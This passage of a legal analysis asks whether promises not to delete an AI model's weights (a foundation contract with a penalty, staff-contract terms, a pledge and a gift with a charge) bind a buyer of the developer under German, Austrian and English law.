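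The promise to Amsel binds nobody, because a model cannot be a creditor. It is also the easiest commitment to fix. If Lindner made the promise to the foundation for Amsel's benefit and a notary recorded it, the foundation could enforce it, and Weber would be bound by it in a merger. Whether Weber would be bound is less certain if Weber bought the assets and kept the name, because the compromise view that IHK Arnsberg describes might release a buyer who receives nothing in return.

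### The uncertain answers

The table lists the online pledge as "probably not" for every deal because it is doubtful that the pledge is a contract. If a court found that it was a contract with particular customers or users, they would be in much the same position as the foundation, but without a penalty clause.

In the asset sales and the division, the promise in the staff contracts probably passes because it is a term of each employment contract, though a court might not accept that a promise about old files belongs to the employment relationship. If Weber keeps the name and registers no exclusion, the employees can also argue that the promise is one of Lindner's business debts, whether or not it relates to employment. In a merger, every contractual obligation passes to Weber whatever its subject, so this question does not arise.

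The insolvency sale is harder. German labour courts protect the buyer from old wage debts because a buyer who had to pay them would offer less, and the employees would gain at the other creditors' expense. A duty not to delete a file next year is not an old wage debt, so the employees could argue that it passes to the buyer like their holiday entitlement. Weber could answer that the promise also reduces what a bidder will pay and so costs the other creditors money. Both arguments are reasonable, but the employees' is perhaps slightly better, because many ordinary terms of employment also reduce the price and nobody doubts that those pass.

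If Weber keeps the name, the foundation contract probably binds it, as promises not to do something have bound other German buyers. The €2 million penalty also helps the foundation, because Weber would have difficulty claiming that a promise was irrelevant to the business when Lindner had risked 2.5% of the sale price on it.

After the division, the new company would hold the weights, but Lindner would owe the promise. During the five years of joint liability, the foundation could probably claim the €2 million from the new company if that company deleted Amsel, but it might not be able to stop the deletion.

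A promise that is worth more is not always more likely to bind the buyer. The foundation contract has €2 million behind it, yet Weber can avoid it with an entry in a register. The promise in the staff contracts has no money behind it and is hard to enforce, but it would probably bind Weber in every deal with a solvent seller. A developer that wanted its promise to survive a sale would therefore do well to make it in both forms.

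The penalty can also influence Weber indirectly. If Weber registers an exclusion and then deletes Amsel, Lindner owes the foundation €2 million. Lindner therefore has a good reason, when negotiating the sale, to insist that Weber either keep the weights or reimburse it for the penalty. Weber would then be bound to Lindner, even though no rule makes it liable to the foundation. This works only while Lindner can expect to pay the penalty. An insolvency administrator who can offer creditors 40% of what they are owed would pay the foundation at most €800,000, and would probably care more about finding a buyer quickly.

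### What changes in Austria and England?

If Lindner were an Austrian company, its contract with the foundation would pass to Weber by default in an asset sale, even if Weber dropped the Lindner name. The foundation could object but would seldom want to, since Weber would have the weights.

Weber might have a better argument many years later. In JUSLINE's *SZ 24/184*, the Austrian Supreme Court held that a lasting contract between two trading businesses in principle binds whoever owns them. It added that a non-compete promise without a time limit holds only while the underlying circumstances remain the same. Weber could apply this to a permanent promise about a model if, for example, storing the weights safely had become far more expensive. An agreement that set a fixed period, or listed the reasons that would justify deletion, would weaken this argument.

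An insolvency sale would be worse for the staff in Austria than in Germany. Under Austrian law, employment contracts do not pass automatically to the buyer when the seller is bankrupt, so the promise in the staff contracts would bind Weber only if Weber agreed. Austria also exempts buyers in insolvency sales from liability for the seller's old debts. A gift with a charge would work much as it does in Germany. The OGH (1978) held that the donor can sue to enforce the charge and that, in case of doubt, a third party who benefits from it can too.

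English law would help the foundation least. The foundation's contract would stay with the developer in every asset sale, and the foundation would have a claim against the buyer only if it could prove that the buyer had deliberately procured a breach. The bonuses would pass to the buyer under TUPE. The promise in the staff contracts probably would too, although employee representatives might give it up in an administration.

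The last row of the table would also be different in Britain, where companies seldom merge by universal succession and a buyer usually acquires the developer's shares instead. After a share purchase, the foundation would be as well protected as in a German merger.

The foundation would have to defend its penalty clause against the English rule on disproportionate sums. Because it exists to preserve AI models, it has a much clearer interest in keeping one than an engineer does. It would still need to explain why €2 million was reasonable for a file that costs little to store, perhaps by pointing out that nobody can replace the file once it is gone.

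English law has no close equivalent of the German gift with a charge. A donor could try to set up a trust for the model, but a trust normally needs a human beneficiary or a charitable purpose. Courts have made a few exceptions for animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), a judge upheld a trust for the care of a dead man's horses and hounds. Later judges have treated these cases as anomalies and been unwilling to add to them, so a trust for a language model would probably fail unless it had a charitable purpose, such as preserving the model for research.

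In England, a developer can bind itself with a deed, a formal document that makes a promise enforceable even if the other side gives nothing in return. If the deed named a foundation, the foundation could sue on it. The deed would still bind the developer after a sale of its shares, but in an asset sale it would bind only the seller.
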